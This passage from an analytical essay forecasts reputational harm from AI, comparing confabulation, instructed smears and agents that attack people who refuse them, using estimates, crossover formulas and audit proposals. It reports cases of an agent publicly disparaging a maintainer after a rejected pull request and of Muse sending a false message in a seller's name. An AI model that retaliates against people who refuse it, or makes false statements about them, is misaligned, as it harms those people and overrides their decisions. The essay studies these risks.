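Dividing both bounds by 361,000 gives an interval of 0.07 to 15 attacks per million rejections. The upper end is 220 times the lower end. Counting the event as 0.75 of a case, based on Shambaugh's odds, lowers the central estimate to 2.1 per million.

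The interval covers only chance, and the denominator introduces larger errors. AIDev's pull requests date from July 2025 or earlier, about half a year before OpenClaw came out, so MJ Rathbun's request is not among them. The 2.8 per million therefore combines an attack by one kind of agent with rejections of another. The five agents that AIDev covers have no known attacks, which puts the 95% upper limit on their rate at about three divided by the number of rejections, or 8 per million.

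Most of the AIDev agents probably also worked under closer supervision. They mostly carried out tasks that users had just given them, whereas MJ Rathbun found its own projects and ran its own blog. If the shares assumed earlier for GitHub apply here, only 1% of rejections (20% × 5%) were made by an identifiable person and involved an agent that was free to respond. The same single attack in about 3,600 such rejections gives a rate of roughly 280 per million.

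These two rates describe the same event but apply to different counts. A forecaster can multiply 2.8 per million by the number of all rejections, or 280 per million by the number of occasions on which an agent was free to respond. Multiplying 2.8 per million by the second number would apply the 1% twice and give a result 100 times too low.

Using a denominator from the right period changes the estimate greatly. Agents' pull requests on GitHub grew about sixfold from March to September 2026, to 110 million a month. If they grew at a constant rate from February, agents opened about 390 million from February to September. If a quarter were rejected and 1% of those rejections qualified, there were about 970,000 occasions. One known attack then gives a rate of about 1 per million, with an interval of 0.03 to 6 per million. This excludes the attack on the student, which also took place on GitHub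 in these months, because it came from a test with safeguards off. Including it would double the estimate.

This lower rate has the opposite weakness, because it counts only reported attacks. If one attack in ten became public, the true rate would be 10 per million.

It seems reasonable to assume between 1 and 300 attacks per million times a person blocks an agent that is free to respond. Both ends of this range depend on assumed shares, and the range applies to software projects. A sales agent that receives nine refusals for every acceptance might attack far less often per refusal, because it can move on to the next customer.

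## Combining the estimates and finding which source grows largest

A forecaster can compare the three estimates once they share a unit and a period. This table converts the earlier examples, with all their assumed shares, into statements a year:

| Source | Calculation | Statements a year |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated statements (ChatGPT only) | 13,000 a day × 365 | 4.7 million |
| Instructed attacks | 1 billion users and the assumed shares | 4 million |
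| Instrumental targeting (GitHub only) | 3.3 million occasions × 1 to 300 per million | 3 to 1,000 |

Coverage is uneven because the confabulation figure excludes Google and the targeting figure includes only code. The estimates for confabulated statements and instructed attacks are so close that doubling one assumed share could reverse their order. The confabulation estimate is between about 4,700 and 1.4 million times the estimate for instrumental targeting. The top of the targeting range looks unlikely, because it implies that agents made nearly 300 attacks on GitHub between February and September 2026, and only one became known.

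### How the uncertainties combine

The estimate of 13,000 damaging falsehoods a day depends on three assumed shares. Suppose each share could be ten times too high or too low, so that the share of false answers, assumed to be 5%, could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. If all three were wrong by the full factor of ten in the same direction, the estimate would be off by a factor of 1,000, and the true number would be 13 or 13 million a day. If the errors are independent, they will usually cancel in part.

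Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to calculate how much they cancel. On a base-10 scale, an error by a factor of ten has a size of 1. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sizes combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

**combined error = √(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.73, and 10^1.73 ≈ 54**

The range is therefore 13,000 divided and multiplied by 54, or roughly 240 to 700,000 a day. With four such factors, we would divide and multiply by 100 instead. *Explicit tracking of uncertainty increases the power of quantitative rule-of-thumb reasoning* (Johnston, Rickett and Jones, 2014) gives the general rule that when the factors have similar uncertainties, the logarithm of the error grows with the square root of their number.

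The distribution is also lopsided. *Charged-Particle Thermonuclear Reaction Rates* (2010) explains that a product of many independent factors tends towards a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale but has a long upper tail on an ordinary one. If the ranges above are 95% ranges, the median is 13,000, but the small chance of a very high number raises the mean to about 100,000. A forecast should state whether it gives the median or the mean.

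Errors that tend to go in the same direction widen the range. If people ask about private individuals' reputations more often than assumed, more messages concern people, more of the answers are false, and more of the false answers are damaging. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors, the factor of 54 becomes about 280.

Errors can also cancel exactly when two estimates depend on the same assumption. The estimate of 3.3 million occasions and both ends of the attack rate, 1 and 300 per million, depend on the assumption that 1% of rejections on GitHub were a person's decision about an agent that was free to respond. If the true share is 3%, there are three times as many occasions but the rate is a third as high, so the number of attacks doesn't change. A forecaster who treated the two estimates as independent would give too wide a range for the number of attacks.

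Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show how misleading single best guesses can be. In their simplified example, the chance of intelligent life arising at a star is the product of nine unknown numbers, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and would almost certainly not be empty. When they instead drew the nine numbers at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21% of the draws.

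This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, can also rank the three sources. The forecaster draws a value for every uncertain factor, calculates all three totals, notes which is largest, and repeats this thousands of times. If the confabulation estimate is uncertain by a factor of 54 and the estimate of instructed attacks by an assumed factor of 100, confabulation exceeds instructed attacks in about 52% of draws. The earlier estimates therefore give almost no indication of which of these two sources produces more statements.

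Johnston and colleagues also use simulation to decide what to measure next. They reduce the spread of one input at a time and see which reduction narrows the result most. If the share of false answers that are damaging is uncertain by a factor of 30 and the other two shares by a factor of 3 each, the result is uncertain by a factor of 42. Measuring the damaging share exactly would reduce that factor to about 5, while measuring either of the others exactly would reduce it only to 36.

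*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving no estimate when an expert's plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100 from bottom to top. The range from 240 to 700,000 exceeds that limit, at about three and a half orders of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues consider trends more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out. For example, a count that always misses nine cases in ten still gives the right growth rate.

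### The crossover formula

Growth rates determine when a small source overtakes a large one. Let source A start out *R* times larger than source B. Each year A grows by a factor *a* and B by a factor *b*. After *t* years, A has grown by aᵗ and B by bᵗ, so they are equal when

R × aᵗ = bᵗ.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives

**t = ln R ÷ (ln b − ln a)**

If source B starts smaller than source A but grows faster, the number of years it takes to catch up is the logarithm of the starting ratio of A to B, divided by the difference between their yearly log growth rates. If B grows no faster than A, it never catches up.

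Suppose there are a million confabulated statements for every attack by an agent, near the upper end of the range above, and confabulation grows 20% a year. If attacks triple every year, they overtake confabulation after

ln 1,000,000 ÷ (ln 3 − ln 1.2) = 13.8 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 15 years.

A severity weight shortens this time. If one public attack counts as much as 1,000 private errors, the starting ratio falls from a million to 1,000:

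| Yearly growth in attacks by agents | Equal weights | One attack = 1,000 private errors |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 15 years | 7.5 years |
| Tenfold | 6.5 years | 3.3 years |

The date is not very sensitive to the starting ratio. If the ratio is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by 2.5 years when attacks triple each year and by 1.1 years when they grow tenfold. Growth rates matter more, since going from threefold to tenfold growth more than halves the time until that date.

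문 (2026), in the Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in October 2025. The number reached 1.2 billion in September 2026, an increase of half in about a year. If traffic also grew by half and the chance of a damaging falsehood per message fell by a fifth, confabulation would grow by the assumed 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2).

The weight of 1,000 is also an assumption, but it isn't outlandish. In the invented month used earlier to compare units, one blog post counted as much as 500 private answers. However, a forecaster should weight the *average* confabulated statement, and some do great damage. Google's summary, for example, allegedly drove away Wolf River Electric's customers. If one in 100 confabulated statements is as harmful as a public attack, the average one does as much harm as 11 private errors instead of one. An attack then outweighs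 it only about 91 times, and attacks that triple every year overtake confabulated statements in about ten years instead of 7.5.

### Instructed attacks as a third curve

Adding instructed attacks changes the picture considerably. In this example, the starting values are rounded from the first table and all the growth rates are assumptions:

| Source | Yearly growth | Now | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
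|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated statements | 1.2× | 5 million | 12 million | 31 million | 77 million |
| Instructed attacks | 1.5× | 4 million | 30 million | 231 million | 1.8 billion |
| Instrumental targeting | 3× | 5 | 1,200 | 295,000 | 72 million |

Instructed attacks overtake confabulation after one year. Instrumental targeting still overtakes confabulation after 15 years, but it takes almost 20 years to overtake instructed attacks and become the largest source.

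Severity weights don't help instrumental targeting overtake instructed attacks if both get the same weight. Smears that people order are usually public too, so if an agent's own attack counts for 1,000 private errors, a similar attack that someone ordered should as well. Instructed attacks are then the largest source from the start, and instrumental targeting still takes almost 20 years to overtake them. Weighting would shorten that wait only if the victims of instrumental targeting suffered more per statement. For instance, if an ordered statement, such as one of twenty fake reviews, counted for 100 private errors while an agent's attack still counted for 1,000, the wait would fall to about 16 years.

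### Why growth will not stay constant

Early growth rates are a poor basis for forecasts that run for years. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that HUMAN Security, a company that protects websites from bots, found that agents sent 2.6 times as many requests in October 2026 as in September. At that rate, traffic would grow about 95,000-fold in a year. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises data from DataDome, a competitor of HUMAN Security, showing that traffic rose 41.5% in a quarter, which is equivalent to fourfold growth in a year. However, half of that traffic came from two of Meta's crawlers, programs that collect web pages. Attacks would overtake confabulation after 11.5 years if they grew fourfold a year, and after 15 months if they grew 95,000-fold a year.

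Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, reports that only 0.2% of visitors to the websites of customers of Packer's detection service were AI assistants operating a browser for someone. At 2.6-fold monthly growth, these assistants would outnumber all of today's visitors within seven months, but Packer compares such extrapolation to a father who plots his newborn's growth and predicts a 17-foot toddler. Definitions of AI agent traffic also differ widely. Five months earlier, *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (Wheatley, 2026) had given the opposite impression.

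Traffic is also only loosely related to how often people refuse agents. In HUMAN's October data, 85% of agents' requests went to product and search pages, where normally nobody refuses them.

#### Limits on refusals

The number of people limits how far instrumental targeting can grow. To match confabulation after 15 years, attacks in the example have to rise from 5 a year to about 78 million. If agents attack as often per refusal as now, refusals would have to rise by the same factor, from 3.3 million a year to about 50 trillion. Each of the world's 8 billion people would then have to refuse an agent about 18 times a day. Long before that, most people would stop answering or leave the decisions to software, and then there would be no person for a refused agent to attack.

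This limit matters much less if attacks are more harmful or more frequent. With a weight of 1,000, the crossover requires about 13 billion refusals a year, fewer than two per person. With the highest attack rate, 300 per million, it requires about 90 billion even at equal weights, or 11 per person. Instrumental targeting can therefore exceed confabulation within this limit, but only if attacks are weighted more heavily or occur more often.

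#### Falling attack rates

The growth factor *b* combines the growth in refusals with the change in the attack rate. If refusals triple and the attack rate halves each year, attacks grow 1.5-fold a year, and the crossover comes after 62 years instead of 15. If the attack rate falls by 60% a year, attacks grow by 20% a year, the same as confabulation, and never overtake it.

A fall of that size has some precedent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combined several measures of AI incidents and several of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Each year, incidents roughly doubled and use grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 56%. The rate still fell in 44 of the 45 variants that left out one or two measures. But there were only three yearly data points, and the incident measures included lawsuits, banned accounts and news reports, none of which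 counts agents' attacks on people. Trout and colleagues also think the worst incidents are getting worse, which a falling rate would not show.

#### Approval rules and blocked agents

One-off measures delay a crossover but don't prevent it. If companies required approval for nine in ten of the agents that can now publish freely, attacks would fall tenfold. If attacks then went back to tripling every year, the crossover would come only 2.5 years later than it otherwise would. A rule has a lasting effect only if it keeps covering new agents as they appear.

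Platforms can also shut agents out. Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026) describes how Joe Thomas, a business owner in South Carolina, gave Meta's personal agent Muse access to his company's Facebook pages. Meta's moderation system then disabled the pages, reportedly because it misidentified the agent as a hacker. Thomas sued Meta, and he says the agent drove the legal response. Such blocks stop an agent from posting on that platform, but they are also obstacles that the agent may react to. Here the block came from a company's moderation system, so there was no obvious individual to attack, and the agent helped its user sue the company instead.

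### Why attacks may come in clusters

The formula describes smooth curves, but real cases may arrive in bursts. Many agents run on the same few models, and their operators copy each other's instruction files. If a widely used agent receives a faulty update, or a popular file makes agents combative, thousands of them may start attacking people in the same week.

The market is concentrated enough for this to matter. Rijo reports that Muse, which launched in September, made 59% of the agent requests HUMAN detected in October, and that agents from Meta and OpenAI together made 89%. Trout and colleagues note that three companies' models account for over 80% of business deployments.

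Using several companies' models may offer less protection than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models make similar errors, especially larger models and models from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies failed in more similar ways than two weak models from the same company. The papers differ on how much the company matters, but in both, more capable models shared more errors. Neither paper studied attacks on people, so it is still a guess that agents would attack people at the same time.

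Clusters change what a forecaster can learn from a quiet year. In this example, every number is an assumption:

> In one world, agents attack people independently of each other, 100 times a year on average. In another, there is a 10% chance each year of a faulty update that causes 1,000 attacks, and otherwise there are none.

Both worlds average 100 attacks a year. In the independent world, almost every year has between 80 and 120. In the clustered world, nine years in ten have none, and there is a 59% chance of seeing no attacks in five years. The earlier interval for the attack rate was based on one known case and on the assumption that attacks are independent, so it should be wider if they come in clusters.

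The other sources also have bursts, such as Grok's surge of sexualised images. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their method, which compares one period with the next, misses a spike that reverses within a period. Yearly totals would hide most of the Grok episode, so forecasters should keep monthly or weekly counts.

### What each additional agent adds

The 15-year crossover was based on the assumption that agents affect only instrumental targeting, but they also add to the other two sources. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* describes a man who drove to a Toronto apartment building to buy a used keyboard. Muse, which was handling the sale for the seller, had sent him the address and then wrote "Yep I'm here!" in the seller's name. The seller was out and knew nothing about it. The message was a confabulated statement about the seller, though it did little damage.

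A forecaster can compare what a single agent adds to each source by reusing the earlier assumptions. Suppose the agent writes 100 texts a year about real people, its owner is as likely to order attacks as the average user, and people refuse it half a time a year when it is free to respond:

| Source | Calculation for one agent | Statements a year |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated statements | 100 texts × 5% false × 1% damaging | 0.05 |
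| Instructed attacks | 0.1% × 4 attempts × 50% × 2 statements | 0.004 |
| Instrumental targeting | 0.5 occasions × 1 to 300 per million | 0.0000005 to 0.00015 |

Each additional agent then adds between about 330 and 100,000 confabulated statements for every attack it makes without being instructed to. If agents write 20 statements per instructed attack instead of two, the estimate for instructed attacks rises to 0.04, close to the estimate for confabulation.

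This changes the crossover. If agents write 5% of all texts about people today, and the confabulation in those texts triples every year as instrumental targeting does, then after several years agents will write nearly all such texts and both sources will grow at the same rate. The ratio of confabulation to instrumental targeting falls from a million to one towards 50,000 to one, then levels off. Even if instrumental targeting is given a weight of 1,000, confabulation remains 50 times larger. Instrumental targeting would overtake confabulation only if attacks *per agent* increased, because people refused each agent more often or agents more readily attacked those who refused.

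Repetition adds to all three sources. If each false statement leads AI systems to produce *m* further ones on average, and each of these does the same, the total is 1/(1 − *m*) times the original number, as long as *m* is below one. With *m* = 0.5, the number doubles. If a chatbot repeats accusations about someone from an agent's blog post, the repetition counts toward instrumental targeting, because the agent's attack made that person a target.

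### The case for each source

Confabulation can happen in any of billions of daily exchanges, without a malicious user or a refusal, and every new product that writes about people creates more opportunities for it. These are good reasons to expect it to remain one of the two largest sources by number, but weaker reasons to expect it to do the most harm, since most private errors have one reader and no consequences. Companies can also reduce the error rate for all their users at once by releasing a better model.

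People who instruct an AI to attack someone want to hurt that person and usually publish the result. When the tools are free and easy to use, as Grok's were, users can produce millions of items within days. But many attackers would have written something by hand anyway, and several statements can harm the same person, as with twenty fake reviews of one dentist. These objections reduce the lead that severity weights give to instructed attacks, but probably don't remove it. If each instructed statement counts for only ten private errors, 4 million of them still outweigh 5 million private errors by eight to one.

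Even at the top of its range, instrumental targeting amounts to 1,000 attacks a year, each weighted as 1,000 private errors. That equals a million private errors, a fifth of the assumed confabulation. Targeting would become the largest source only if the attack rate were far higher than the known cases suggest, or rose a great deal. The case for this is that an agent can research a victim, publish an attack and do the same after the next refusal, without anyone wishing harm. Attacks by private email could also be common without appearing in any count, and self-hosted agents may keep running on old models.

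### Updating the forecast

Forecasting incidents is established practice in other safety-critical fields but barely exists for AI, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). A forecaster therefore has to build the routine from scratch, starting with exact questions. Mengesha and colleagues use a template with four parts, which are who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts, and over what period. Applied to instrumental targeting, it gives this question:

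> Among maintainers of public software projects who reject an agent's contribution, how many does the agent publicly disparage, without instruction, per calendar year?

Four numbers deserve regular checks:

- **False and damaging claims about people**, as a share of a random sample of AI answers, together with the number of answers. OpenAI updates its usage data regularly, but these exclude business accounts and its coding agent Codex.
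- **Harassing answers per conversation turn**, which OpenAI estimated at 0.056% for GPT-5.5, together with the number of statements that users go on to publish.
- **Refusals of agents by identifiable people**, starting with rejected pull requests on GitHub.
- **Attacks per refusal**, from samples in which someone checks the agents' actions and the operators' instructions.

Only the usage data and GitHub's pull requests have anything like a regular public series.

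News-based counts need correcting before they enter the forecast. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that estimates how long incidents take to reach a database and adjusts recent counts for incidents not yet recorded. For example, if 60% of incidents normally appear within three months, 30 recorded cases from a month that ended three months ago suggest a total of about 50. The model also uses Google search trends to separate growing public attention from growing risk.

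Forecasters can then classify each source by whether exposure and harm per exposure rose or fell. Mengesha and colleagues tried this on chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in the United States. They estimated that such conversations tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The risk per conversation fell by nearly half, although total harm increased. After allowing for uncertainty, their method gave only a 59% probability that this classification was right. It couldn't classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers don't report their attempts. Instructed attacks pose the same problem.

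#### Scoring an old forecast

The simplest way to score a numerical forecast is by the size of its error on a logarithmic scale. If the forecast was 13,000 and a later audit finds 40,000, the error is log₁₀(40,000 ÷ 13,000), or about 0.5, half an order of magnitude. Forecasters should also score each factor separately, because the total can be right by luck if one share was three times too high and another three times too low. They should then compare the result with a simple baseline, such as assuming that next year will be like this year.

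The 95% ranges need a separate check. Over many forecasts, about 95% of the true values should fall within them. One success is weak evidence that the ranges are accurate, because a range as wide as 240 to 700,000 could easily contain the true value even if the forecast were poor.

For yes-or-no questions, the *Brier score* is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that researchers will confirm at least three attacks by agents in 2027 scores 0.49 if they do and 0.09 if they don't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites scores of 0.107 to 0.126 for the combined predictions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, although its questions may be easier than questions like this one.

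#### Results that should change the ranking

A second known attack by an agent would double the estimated rate but should not change the ranking. If each attack counts as much as 1,000 private errors, agents would need to make about 5,000 attacks a year to match 5 million private errors. At the present 3.3 million occasions a year, that is about 1,500 attacks per million occasions.

An audit of 10,000 refusals could test this, if the agents were free to respond and the auditors could see what the agents did next, including in private messages. At 1,500 per million, the audit should find about 15 attacks. If it found that many, from several unrelated agents, instrumental targeting should be ranked alongside confabulation. If all 15 came from one faulty version, the auditors should recount without it to see whether the problem was wider. If they found none and the cases were independent, the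 rate would very probably be below 300 per million, and instrumental targeting would stay in third place for now.

This audit could not show that instrumental targeting outranks 4 million equally harmful instructed attacks, because even one attack after every refusal would total only 3.3 million. Instrumental targeting would rank higher only if there were many more refusals, if each refusal led to several statements, or if people ordered far fewer attacks than assumed. New evidence could much more easily change the order of confabulated statements and instructed attacks. Either is currently about equally likely to be more numerous, so the first good measurement of one of them should settle the order.
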